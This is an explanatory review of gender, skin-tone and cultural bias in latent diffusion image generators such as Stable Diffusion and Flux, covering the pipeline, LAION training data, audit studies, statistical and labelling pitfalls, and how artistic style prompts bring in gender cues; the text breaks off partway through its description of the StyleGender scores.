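# Bias in latent diffusion image generators: what style prompts bring back, and how much of it comes from the training data

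## How a prompt becomes a picture, and where bias can enter

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, and Flux, which Black Forest Labs introduced in 2024, are two well-known generators that anyone can download. Both are latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the picture. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, with the prompt guiding each step.

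The people in pictures made by latent diffusion image generators are skewed by gender, skin tone and culture. The skew shifts with the wording of the prompt and can change when the user adds a style prompt, which names a style, medium, camera look or period. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the pictures and captions in the training data and how much from the system that turns a prompt into an image. Following their tests requires knowing how that system works.

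### From words to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that Stable Diffusion later used. Suppose a user types "a portrait of a lawyer, Baroque style" into one of the 1.x versions.

The prompt first goes to the text encoder, a separately trained network. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. The rest of the system works only with these numbers.

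A picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 colour values, and working on them directly takes a lot of computation. The model instead works on a compressed form called the latent, a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers. An autoencoder, a pair of networks, compresses pictures into this form and restores them. To start a new picture, the program fills the latent with random numbers, called noise. Different noise produces a different lawyer, so a single picture is not evidence of bias. A skew is visible only across many random starts with the same prompt.

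Then a denoising network estimates which part of the latent is noise, and the sampler (the procedure that runs the trained model) removes some of it. The two repeat this for a set number of steps: Rombach and colleagues used 200 for their sample pictures, and 50 is also common. The prompt enters at every step through cross-attention, which computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

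Here $Q$ comes from the picture in progress, $K$ and $V$ come from the encoded prompt, and $d$ is a scaling constant. For each region of the latent, the network scores how relevant each token is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in the tokens' content in those proportions. The word "Baroque" can therefore affect the face as well as the background. A separate setting, the guidance scale, controls how strongly the sampler pushes the picture towards the prompt.

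Finally, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass, adding fine detail. The denoising network has already determined most of the composition, so the decoder is unlikely to skew who appears in the picture.

### What the model learns from captions

To train the denoising network, developers take a picture with its caption, compress the picture, and add a random amount of noise. The network receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the encoded caption $\tau(y)$, and estimates the noise $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error:

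$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

The error falls whenever the network uses a regularity that links captions to pictures, even though the formula has no term for gender, profession or style. Suppose nine in ten training pictures with "lawyer" in the caption show a man. When the latent is nearly all noise, an estimate that leans towards a man's face and clothes will have a lower error on average, because the network has little other information to use. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* that the best prediction from pure noise is based on the average of the data.

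If nine in ten training images for a prompt show a man, a model that matched its data perfectly would draw a man nine times in ten. If it draws a man in 97 of 100 pictures, the excess is called amplification. Rombach and colleagues warned in their first paper that deep learning systems tend to "reproduce or exacerbate" biases in the data, but they left open how far their own design misrepresents its training data.

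### LAION and the models trained on it

The pairs of pictures and captions come from the web. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) released 400 million of them in *LAION-400M*, and Rombach and colleagues trained their first text-to-image model on that set. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) followed with 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text.

Schuhmann and colleagues built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by keeping images that had alt-text, the text that a web page supplies for screen readers and for images that fail to load. Alt-text is often a poor description, and may be a string of keywords or spam aimed at search engines. They therefore used CLIP, an OpenAI network that measures how well a text fits an image, and dropped every English pair that scored below 0.28. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates.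 They concede that a dataset filtered this way takes on CLIP's own flaws and biases.

The Stable Diffusion versions differ in both their data and their text encoders. In the table below, the encoders listed for the first three models come from *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). The details of Flux come from *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, in which Greenberg (2025) worked them out from the public code. Most of the rest comes from the developers' model cards: *Stable Diffusion v1 1* and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2 1* and *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium*.

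| Model | Text encoder | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | CLIP ViT-L | Subsets of the English part of LAION-5B |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | OpenCLIP ViT-H | Subsets of LAION-5B, filtered for explicit images |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | An internal dataset |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and T5-XXL | Synthetic data and filtered public data, not itemised |
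| Flux.1 | T5, plus a CLIP summary of the whole prompt | Undisclosed |

OpenCLIP is an open re-creation of CLIP, trained on LAION data. T5 is a Google language model that learned from text alone. Newer systems go further in using language models as encoders. For example, *i1* (2026), an open recipe for building an image generator, tests general-purpose models such as Qwen3.

Of the five models in the table, only the 1.x and 2.x models have known training pictures, so any comparison between output and training data has to use them, even though they are the oldest. A count made in LAION-400M describes the data of the 2021 model, which is related to, but not the same as, the data of Stable Diffusion 1.x.

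In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the encoded prompt stays fixed while the picture forms. For later models, Esser and colleagues replaced this with joint attention, in which text and picture influence each other, and Flux does much the same. This makes it harder to isolate the encoder's contribution. In Stable Diffusion 3 models, *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) found that attention to CLIP's tokens concentrates on particular regions, while attention to T5's tokens spreads to related ones. For example, the attention for "blue sky" sometimes extended to the sea.

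### What the prompt leaves open

The prompt "A portrait of a lawyer, Baroque style" doesn't specify gender, ethnicity or age, but a painted face can hardly avoid suggesting them. The model fills in these details based on what was associated with "lawyer", "portrait" and "Baroque" in its training data.

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues point out in *Stable Bias* that generated figures have no gender or other identity of their own, only features that viewers read as social markers. When researchers report a share of women, they are reporting the share of figures that a person or a classifier took for women.

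Small additions to a prompt can change how the model fills in details the prompt leaves out. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for natural-sounding prompts that don't mention gender but produce images skewed toward one gender. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. A long description of a doctor with "compassionate eyes" and a warm smile gave 85% women in Stable Diffusion 1.5. If describing someone's expression can have this much effect, naming an artistic tradition probably has some effect too, but its size has to be measured.

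The examples so far concern how often a group appears. If that share differs from a stated baseline, there is a demographic skew. A presentation difference concerns how a group is shown when it does appear. If the Baroque prompt gave equal numbers of men and women, but the men sat among law books and the women stood at a window, the images would still be biased.

*Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) compared 50 generated photographs for each of 93 stigmatised identities, such as people with psoriasis or people who inject drugs, with photographs of "a person". In Stable Diffusion XL, about 60% of the stigmatised identities had less varied skin tones than people without a stigma. Because each prompt named its group, this result shows how alike the group's members looked, not how often the group appeared.

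### Three baselines for a skew

Whether the share of women in generated images is too high or too low depends on the baseline. Studies use equal shares, the real population, or the training data, often without explaining their choice.

Luccioni and colleagues had three image systems depict 146 professions and ran a captioning program over the results. Of the captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that contained a gendered word, 38.0% referred to a woman. For Stable Diffusion 2 the figure was 33.5%. US labour statistics put women at 47.0% of these professions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore fell 12 points short of equal shares and 9 points short of the workforce. (These are averages over many professions, and they depend on the captioning program, which has biases of its own.)

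The same figures are not enough to tell how the model compares with its training data. If women made up 38% of the matching training pictures, the model reproduced the skew in its data. If they made up 45%, the model amplified the skew, and if they made up 30%, the model reduced it.

Whether a model counts as biased can also depend on the standard of comparison. For example, women might hold 30% of the jobs in a profession but appear in only 20% of the matching training pictures, while a model shows women in 30% of the pictures it generates. The model is biased if the standard is equal shares, but accurate if the standard is the real population. Compared with its training data, it has reduced the skew.

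The baseline should depend on the question. Equal shares suit someone who thinks pictures shouldn't favour any gender when the prompt doesn't mention one. Someone who wants pictures to reflect the world can compare them with the real population, but must first choose which population. Nearly all lawyers in seventeenth-century Europe were men, so a set of Baroque-style pictures showing only male lawyers looks accurate if the prompt describes a historical scene, but skewed if it describes a modern lawyer painted in an old style. Only a comparison with the training data can show whether the model added to the skew. This baseline is also the hardest to establish, because someone has to decide which of several billion pictures match the prompt.

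### Where bias can enter

The pipeline offers at least six places to look.

- The image data may show some groups rarely, or mostly in certain roles. Filters can make this worse. Luccioni and colleagues recount that when OpenAI removed explicit images from the training data of its DALL-E 2 generator, the bias increased.
- The captions decide which pictures teach the model which words. If web pages tend to label a man "lawyer" and a woman "female lawyer", the plain word will go mostly with men, even in a collection with many women lawyers. Captions need not come from people, either: for Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues had a vision-language model write half of them.
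- The text encoder brings associations from its own training data. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million pairs from the web, gathered through some 500,000 search queries with at most 20,000 pairs for each, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The company never released them.
- Automatic rewriting may change the prompt before the model receives it. Some services expand a short prompt into a longer one, and some developers put a standing instruction in front of the prompt when a language model serves as the encoder. Luccioni and colleagues describe the biases of such prompt enhancement as poorly understood and largely undocumented.
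- The sampler has settings of its own, among them the number of steps, the added randomness and the guidance scale. Two people can run the same model on the same prompt with different settings and get different sets of pictures.
- The style words belong to the user's input, but they shift which part of the training data bears on the picture. "Baroque" draws on captions of old paintings and their reproductions, where the sitters are a different population from the people in stock photographs.

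The items in this list do not divide cleanly into data (the first two) and process (the rest), though it is fair to ask how far biases follow directly from the training data and how far the model produces them. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) frame their study, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, around a question of this sort.

The text encoder is the clearest case of a component that can bring in bias from data other than the generator's training set. *Padding Tone* (2025) lists Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux among the models that keep the encoder frozen, meaning that training the generator leaves it unchanged. The 1.x versions also freeze it. Someone who studies LAION and the generator can therefore treat the encoder as fixed, but everything it contributes was learned from a different dataset. In the 2021 model, however, Rombach and colleagues trained the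 encoder and generator together on the same image-text pairs.

The training data is partly the product of earlier models, so a bias attributed to the data may come from one of them. CLIP scores determined which image-text pairs stayed in LAION, and a captioning model generated half the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 3.

Researchers can still change one part and hold the others fixed. If the skew changes when they swap the encoder, then the encoder matters in that system. The swap doesn't show whether the cause is the encoder's design or the images and text it was trained on, and if that training data is unpublished, as with CLIP, outsiders have no direct way to check.

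## Measuring the skew under plain prompts

To learn what a style prompt changes, researchers first need to know whom the model draws when the prompt names no style. They audit the model by writing plain prompts, generating many pictures from each, labeling the people in them, and comparing each group's share with a baseline.

### How an audit works

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran a typical audit on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium. They put 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female, into five templates, including "a photo of a {occupation}", "a headshot of a {occupation}" and "a person working as a {occupation}". For each occupation, each model produced 20 pictures per template, or 100 in total, which made 8,000 pictures across the four models.

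No template mentions gender. Using several templates reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of one phrase for a property of the model. Words like "photo" and "headshot" may have their own effects, which need separate tests.

The random noise that starts each picture depends on a number called the seed. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 seeds throughout, so other researchers can reproduce their pictures, but all their results come from those 20 starting points. DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis program, then labelled each picture "man" or "woman".

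For the baseline, Gupta and Brown took the share of women in each occupation from US labour statistics for 2023. Matching a prompt to an official category takes some judgement. Women make up 48% of scientists, but about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. For "cleaner", they combined janitors (29% women) with housekeeping cleaners (89% women) and used 46%. If 40% of the cleaners a model drew were women, it would underrepresent women relative to the combined figure but overrepresent them relative to the figure for janitors.

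### How many pictures are enough

Suppose a model draws 6 women in 20 pictures of lawyers. The best estimate of the true share is 30%, but another 20 pictures could easily contain four women or nine. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true shares that are compatible with the count. If $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of pictures and $z = 1.96$, a standard formula for the interval is

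$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If 6 of 20 pictures show women, the 95% confidence interval for the share of women runs from about 15% to 52%, so the model might draw men and women equally often. If 30 of 100 pictures show women, the interval runs from about 22% to 40%, which makes equal shares implausible. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many pictures.

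Small samples are even less reliable for comparing two models or two versions of a prompt. In 20 pictures each, two models with the same underlying skew could easily produce 6 and 10 women.

The formula covers only random sampling error. It assumes every label is correct and doesn't account for the choice of prompts. A thousand pictures from one template give a precise estimate for that template, but that estimate may be a poor guide to results from a different wording.

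### The first audits

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues generated 100 Stable Diffusion pictures for each of ten occupations, with the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation. To label them, they used CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. They ran it on photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender, and averaged the lists for each group. Each generated picture then got the label of the group whose average was closest to its own list.

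By this method, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in the US workforce. All the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were female. Sampling error can't explain the result for software developers, since 99 in 100 implies a true share of about 95% or more. The labels might explain some of it, because a face that a viewer might call Latino or Middle Eastern had to be labeled White, Black or Asian.

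Bianchi and colleagues call the excess "stereotype amplification", but they measured it against the workforce, not the training data.

They also asked for pictures of men of different nationalities with their cars. The American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's and the Iraqi's were in bad condition. They offered these pictures as striking examples and did not count how often the pattern occurred.

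Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, examined whom Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws when the prompt is only "a front-facing photo of a person". They generated 50 pictures for this prompt and 50 for each of 135 others that added a gender, a continent or a country. To compare two prompts, they used CLIP to score the similarity of every picture from one to every picture from the other, then averaged the 2,500 scores. A score near 1 means two pictures are very alike.

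Pictures of "a person" were most similar to pictures of a man (0.64), followed by a woman (0.59) and a person of nonbinary gender (0.41). Among countries, the closest were the USA (0.77) and Australia (0.74), and the furthest were Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31). Ghosh and Caliskan also compared pairs of pictures by eye, and their ratings largely matched the scores.

These numbers measure similarity, so we can't tell from a gap of 0.05 between "man" and "woman" how many of the 50 people looked like men. Clothing, lighting and background can also affect similarity. The evidence on nationality is stronger because the gaps are much larger and the pictures showed a clear difference in skin tone.

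Another early audit found a different gender default. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, labelled pictures by hand and found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to draw women for "portrait of a person". They had only 24 pictures for this prompt, to which they had added "Kodak Portra 400", the name of a colour film, to get realistic photographs. The two studies differ in model version, prompt wording, sample size and method, so it isn't clear why they disagree.

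Luccioni and colleagues wanted to avoid deciding the gender or ethnicity of people who don't exist. They first generated 2,040 reference pictures from prompts that combined four gender terms with 17 terms for ethnicity, including unspecified options. They used a program to sort these pictures into 24 clusters by visual similarity, then described each cluster by the most common words in its prompts and assigned each picture of a profession to a cluster.

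The largest cluster contained 40.1% of the profession pictures. Its reference pictures came mostly from prompts that specified "man" or no gender, together with "White" or "Caucasian". The table divides the 146 professions into five groups by the share of women in each profession's US workforce. For each group, it gives the share of pictures in clusters where "woman" was a leading prompt word.

| Professions, by share of women | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
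|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce's gender balance in professions dominated by one gender but fell well short of it in the others. An average over all professions hides this difference. Both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL-E 2 also fell short on ethnicity. Black workers made up 22.1% of the workforce in the professions where their share was highest, but clusters associated with "Black" held 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of those professions and 4.5% of DALL-E 2's.

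Cluster shares don't directly measure the share of women, because a picture that most viewers would take for a woman can land in a cluster where "woman" is not a leading word. Luccioni and colleagues' confidence intervals are narrow, mostly within 0.6 points, but they don't account for the choice of clusters.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

The 2026 comparison by Gupta and Brown shows how the skew changed in later models. In the table, a negative gap means that women made up a smaller share of the people a model drew than of the workforce.

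| Model | Men, all 20 occupations | Gap to workforce, all 20 (points) | Gap, historically female occupations (points) | Sensitivity to wording | Labelled white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 | −41.1 | 9.6 | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 | −39.8 | 12.0 | 57.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | −31.2 | −45.9 | 12.0 | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 | −26.0 | 13.3 | 62.0% |

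Men appeared in 76.4% of the pictures. Women make up about half the workforce on average across these 20 occupations, so the overall baseline is almost the same whether it comes from equal shares or labour statistics. For individual occupations, the gaps are often much larger than the sampling error of about 10 points. Women are 82% of US social workers but were 22% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. They are 48% of scientists but made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures, depending on the model.

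Versions 1.5 and 2.1 were statistically indistinguishable. XL was worse than both, and 3 Medium was the best of the four. 3 Medium improved almost entirely in historically female occupations, where the share of men fell from 65.5% in XL to 45.2%. Judging by the published figures, men still made up about 95% of the pictures in historically male occupations, compared with 96% or 97% in XL. The share of men among pilots rose to 98% in 3 Medium, from 80–88% in the earlier models.

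Gupta and Brown ran all four models at 512 by 512 pixels, but XL's default is 1024 by 1024. The smaller size might have affected who appeared in XL's pictures, so the test is worth repeating at the default size.

To measure sensitivity to wording, Gupta and Brown calculated the share of men for each of the five templates and took the standard deviation of the five shares. The average standard deviation across occupations rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in 3 Medium. They conclude that newer models are less consistent across prompts.

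Much of this index could be chance. With only 20 pictures per template, the shares would vary even if wording had no effect. The standard deviation from chance alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{20}}$$

which is about 11 points when the true share $p$ is 50% and about 7 points when it is 90%. The rise is harder to dismiss. On average, the shares in version 1.5 and 3 Medium were about equally far from 50%, so chance should have added a similar amount to both. None of the study's ten significance tests covers the rise, however. A repeat with 100 pictures per template would cut the noise by more than half.

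The racial labels moved in a different direction from the gender labels. The share of people labelled white rose slightly over the four generations and averaged 59.1%. About 16% were labelled Asian, 9.7% Black, 8.9% Middle Eastern, 6.0% Latino Hispanic and 0.7% Indian. Gupta and Brown did not compare these shares with the workforce, so the figures measure how varied the pictures were but not whether any group appeared less often than its share of the jobs would predict.

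Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations, with 20 pictures of each. Men appeared in 16 of its 20 pictures of programmers (80%), compared with 97% to 100% of those from the Stable Diffusion models. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-image-1 is about 58% to 92%, so the difference is probably real. But they chose the five occupations because the older models had done badly on them, which tilts the comparison in favour of GPT-image-1.

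### Skin tone and stigmatised identities

A program can measure skin tone from an image's pixels without classifying anyone by race. Wilson and colleagues measured it this way in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, using the 93 stigmatised identities described earlier. Their prompts specified daylight and a neutral background to limit the effect of lighting. They used a program to find the skin in each picture, then converted the skin's colour to CIELAB, a system in which equal distances between colours look about equally large to people. CIELAB's lightness scale runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

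For stigmatised identities, the average lightness fell from 66.5 in version 1.5 to 59.6 in version 2.1 and 57.5 in XL. It fell almost as much for Wilson and colleagues' comparison prompt, "a person" with no stigma, from 66.8 in version 1.5 to 58.3 in XL. This weakens their interpretation that the association between stigma and darker skin is growing.

The evidence is stronger for prompts that named an ethnic group, where average lightness fell from 62.2 in version 1.5 to 48.9 in XL. For Black or African American people, it fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7 in XL, well beyond the general darkening.

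Skin tones also became more alike. Wilson and colleagues measured how far each picture's skin tone was from the average for its prompt, using a scale on which people can barely see differences below 5. The average distance for stigmatised identities fell from 8.2 in version 1.5 to 4.6 in XL. For "a person" it fell from 8.0 to 4.8, so most of this change wasn't specific to stigmatised identities either.

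In XL, 64.8% of the pictures of stigmatised people had smaller colour differences than the average for "a person". (The abstract gives 60.3%, but the results section reports that figure for version 2.1.) The baseline is 50 pictures from a single prompt, so if those pictures happened to be unusually varied or uniform, the result would shift for all 93 identities.

### Two commercial generators

Researchers know roughly what they are testing with the Stable Diffusion models, because those models are open, but with commercial services they see only the prompt and the picture. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available on January 28, 2026. Each model produced 400 pictures for each of four prompts, all followed by the word "photorealistic". The table shows the share of pictures that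 DeepFace labelled as women.

| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| a person | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| an individual | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| someone | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The two models had opposite defaults. Women made up 61.5% of the pooled pictures, a figure that describes neither model. With 400 pictures per prompt, sampling error is at most about 5 points, so the jump for "someone" in GPT Image 1.5 is far too large to be chance. Anyone who tested only "someone" would have concluded that the model favours women.

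Balestri suggests that Gemini's skew might come from overcorrecting an earlier male bias, and the GPT model's from following web data more closely. The audit cannot test either idea because it covers only the output of each service, and hidden changes to the prompt could have contributed to the skew.

DeepFace labelled 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as white, but skin tone differed more between the two models. On the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), Gemini's pictures of "a person" averaged 5.1 and GPT's averaged 3.5. DeepFace therefore labelled many people with medium skin tones as white. Those labels could be classifier errors or could be reasonable given the people's other features, and the audit does not show which.

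### How the labels go wrong

A classifier's mistakes can create a skew or hide one. Let $p$ be the true share of women, $a$ the fraction of women that the classifier labels as men, and $b$ the fraction of men that it labels as women. The audit will report a share of

$$q = p(1-a) + (1-p)b$$

If the true share is 30%, $a$ is 10% and $b$ is 4%, the reported share is 29.8% because the errors nearly cancel out. If the true share is only 2%, the same classifier gives a reported share of 5.7%, almost three times the true one.

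Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace by having one author label 50 pictures by hand. The labels matched DeepFace's in 48 cases, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 87% to 99%. Even if 13% of all DeepFace's labels were wrong and every mistake labeled a woman as a man, men would still make up 63% of the pictures. The 11-point difference between XL and 3 Medium is less certain than the male majority, because DeepFace might make more mistakes on one model's pictures than on the other's.

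In a larger and more encouraging check, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested DeepFace and two other classifiers on 1,832 faces from Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The three agreed closely on gender, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the prompts asked for specific groups, such as "a group of three Black women", which probably made the faces easy to label. Faces from a plain prompt may be more ambiguous.

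Error rates can also differ between groups. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a classifier that judged attractiveness was wrong for 23% of female faces and 9% of male faces. An overall accuracy figure would not show this difference, so anyone checking a classifier should hand-label enough pictures from each group to estimate the error rates separately.

The available categories also affect the result. DeepFace has only two gender labels, so it must classify an androgynous figure as a man or a woman. Racial categories vary between studies. Plitsis and colleagues used a classifier that groups white, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic people together. Merging the labels this way would raise the "white" share in Gupta and Brown's pictures from 59% to 74%.

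Separate totals for gender and race can hide a missing group. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested eight generators and found no young Black women in the output of four. In the other four, young Black women averaged 1.3%, compared with the 5.3% expected from the separate shares for age, gender and race.

Some researchers use skin tone as a stand-in for ethnicity, but skin tone varies widely within every ethnic group. If a model drew Black people with a realistic range of skin tones, an audit that counted only dark skin would miss some of them. Wilson and colleagues therefore report skin tone without inferring race. Skin tone is also hard to measure. Balestri found that the women in the pictures often wore blush or warm make-up, which made their measured skin tone darker.

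People also have trouble classifying skin colour. For *A Friendly Face*, Fraser and two colleagues labelled every picture themselves. Their agreement scores were 0.75 to 0.92 for gender but only 0.54 to 0.64 for skin colour. They blame varied lighting and the lack of sharp boundaries between categories.

Pictures without a clear face are another source of error. Fraser and colleagues removed pictures with no visible cues, Wilson and colleagues excluded pictures that were less than 10% skin, and *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for social biases, discards pictures that its labelling model repeatedly fails to process. Discarding pictures is harmless only if they resemble the rest. Suppose an audit drops 20 of 100 pictures and finds 24 women in the remaining 80. It would report 30% women, but the share in the full set could be from 24% to 44%.

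Safety filters can remove pictures before anyone labels them. Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion blacked out 17 of 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru as too explicit. The remaining pictures scored much higher for sexual content than pictures of British women, and including the blacked-out ones would presumably have widened the gap.

If an audit keeps every picture, some labels might rest on clothes or background, because DeepFace has a setting that makes it return a label even when it finds no face. Gupta and Brown used this setting, but they report that DeepFace found a face in every picture. An audit should report how many pictures for each prompt lacked a usable face, especially if it also tests painted or abstract styles.

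Finally, the judge may have learned from the same kind of data as the generator. One of the models that Luccioni and colleagues used to describe and cluster pictures was trained partly on LAION-400M, which comes from the same web archive as Stable Diffusion's training data. If both models learned to associate scrubs with women, the generator will draw more women as nurses and the judge will be more likely to label an ambiguous nurse as a woman, so the audit will exaggerate the skew.

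Ghosh and Caliskan defend their use of CLIP by noting that Stable Diffusion relies on it too. That is a weak defence, because a shared bias makes it harder to separate the generator's errors from errors in the measurement. Their manual comparisons are better evidence.

Newer audits often use a vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture, as the judge, and these models can be unreliable in other ways. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) asked a small model to choose the best of several pictures. The model picked the first picture shown in 49% of cases, compared with 28% expected by chance, and changing the order altered its choice for 60% of prompts. A larger model showed almost no such bias. Choosing a favourite is a different task from labelling gender, but auditors should still test the judge on the kind of pictures and questions they will use. In *BAFIS*, Klassert,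 Ulges and Fu (2026) collected people's ratings of bias in five image generators and found that the standard automatic measures only partly matched those ratings.

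## Testing what an artistic style does to the people shown

After an audit with plain prompts has shown whom a model draws by default, a researcher can add only the name of an artistic style to the same prompts and compare the people in the images. The style might change how often a group appears, how the model portrays it, or both. The most careful evidence so far is about portrayal.

### Why a style word is more than a filter

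Before latent diffusion models existed, *Biases in Generative Art* (Srinivasan and Uchino, 2020) argued that an artistic style involves more than colours and textures. To an art historian, a style belongs to a time and a place and has preferred subjects. Portraits, for example, usually showed royalty, aristocrats and other prominent people. Photo apps treat a style such as "oil painting" as a filter that changes the colours and textures but leaves the person alone, and much early research on computer-made art did the same. The paper also described an app, AIportraits, that redrew users' photographs in the manner of famous portraits and lightened the skin of people of colour, including the actress Tessa Thompson.

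A latent diffusion model learns "Rococo" from pictures whose captions contain the word. Nothing in the training marks which features belong to the style and which to the subject. If many of the pictures show women in silk dresses in gardens, the model will lower its error by drawing women, silk and gardens whenever the caption contains "Rococo".

In *Investigating Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues searched 12 million LAION captions for the names of artists, movements and media. After removing duplicates and very common words such as "photograph", they had 511,921 pictures with 3,840 different style tags. Some popular artists appeared far more often than others, so a single painter's favourite subjects can dominate what a model learns about a style.

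Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025), in *The Cow of Rembrandt*, examined how far Stable Diffusion XL separates subject from style. They combined 80 subjects with 50 artists and movements in 16,000 prompts. For each picture, they used the cross-attention weights to map the regions that the subject word and the style word influenced most. They measured how much the two maps overlapped and subtracted this from the average overlap between either word and the rest of the prompt. A positive result means the subject and style words act on separate regions more than other pairs of words do.

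The result was positive on average, which supports the idea of a partial separation. It was 0.43 for "giraffe" but only 0.03 for "person", the lowest of all 80 subjects, so style words overlap with people more than with giraffes. Framing may explain part of this difference, because a portrait leaves little background for the style word to act on. Among movements, Baroque had the lowest value (0.07), and Rembrandt was the only artist with a negative one (−0.07). The maps show where a word has influence, but not what it changes there.

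Two of the pictures are easier to interpret. When the prompt was for a cow in Rembrandt's style, the model put clothes on the cow. When it was for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, the model added a woman.

### The StyleGender dataset

Riccio, Doh and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Artifacts from Art History to Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether styles carry gender roles with them. Their dataset, StyleGender, contains about 74,000 pictures in 19 styles, including real paintings and pictures generated by two models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux.1-dev.

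The 18,631 real works, mostly paintings, come from WikiArt, an online collection whose users tag works by style and subject. Of these, 10,557 show women and 8,074 show men. Riccio and colleagues found them through tags such as "female portraits", "queens" and "mother" for women, and "male portraits", "kings" and "boys" for men. They then checked the pictures by hand and removed any that clearly showed both genders.

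This selection favours works in which gender was already part of the subject. There was a tag for mothers but none for fathers, and a painting of a married couple could not be included. The differences between men and women are therefore probably larger in this sample than in art history as a whole.

Riccio and colleagues generated the first set of pictures from simple prompts that varied only in gender term, framing, pose and style. One prompt asked for a Baroque painting of a female character facing the viewer and visible from head to toe. Each model made 250 pictures of women and 250 of men for every style, for 19,000 in total.

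For the second set, Riccio and colleagues matched each prompt to a real painting. They told Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model, to describe the painting's people, clothing, poses, colours and lighting, but not its style or artist. A program deleted any remaining style or period words, shortened the caption to 60 tokens, and replaced neutral words such as "figure" with "woman" or "man". The researchers then added the name of the style and gave the same prompt to both models, which produced two new pictures for each painting and allowed a direct comparison.

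### Two scores for gender cues

StyleGender's scores measure how much a picture reveals about a person's gender after most of the picture has been removed. If a classifier can still tell pictures of women from pictures of men, the pictures differ in something other than faces and bodies. Riccio and colleagues call such a cue a gender artifact.

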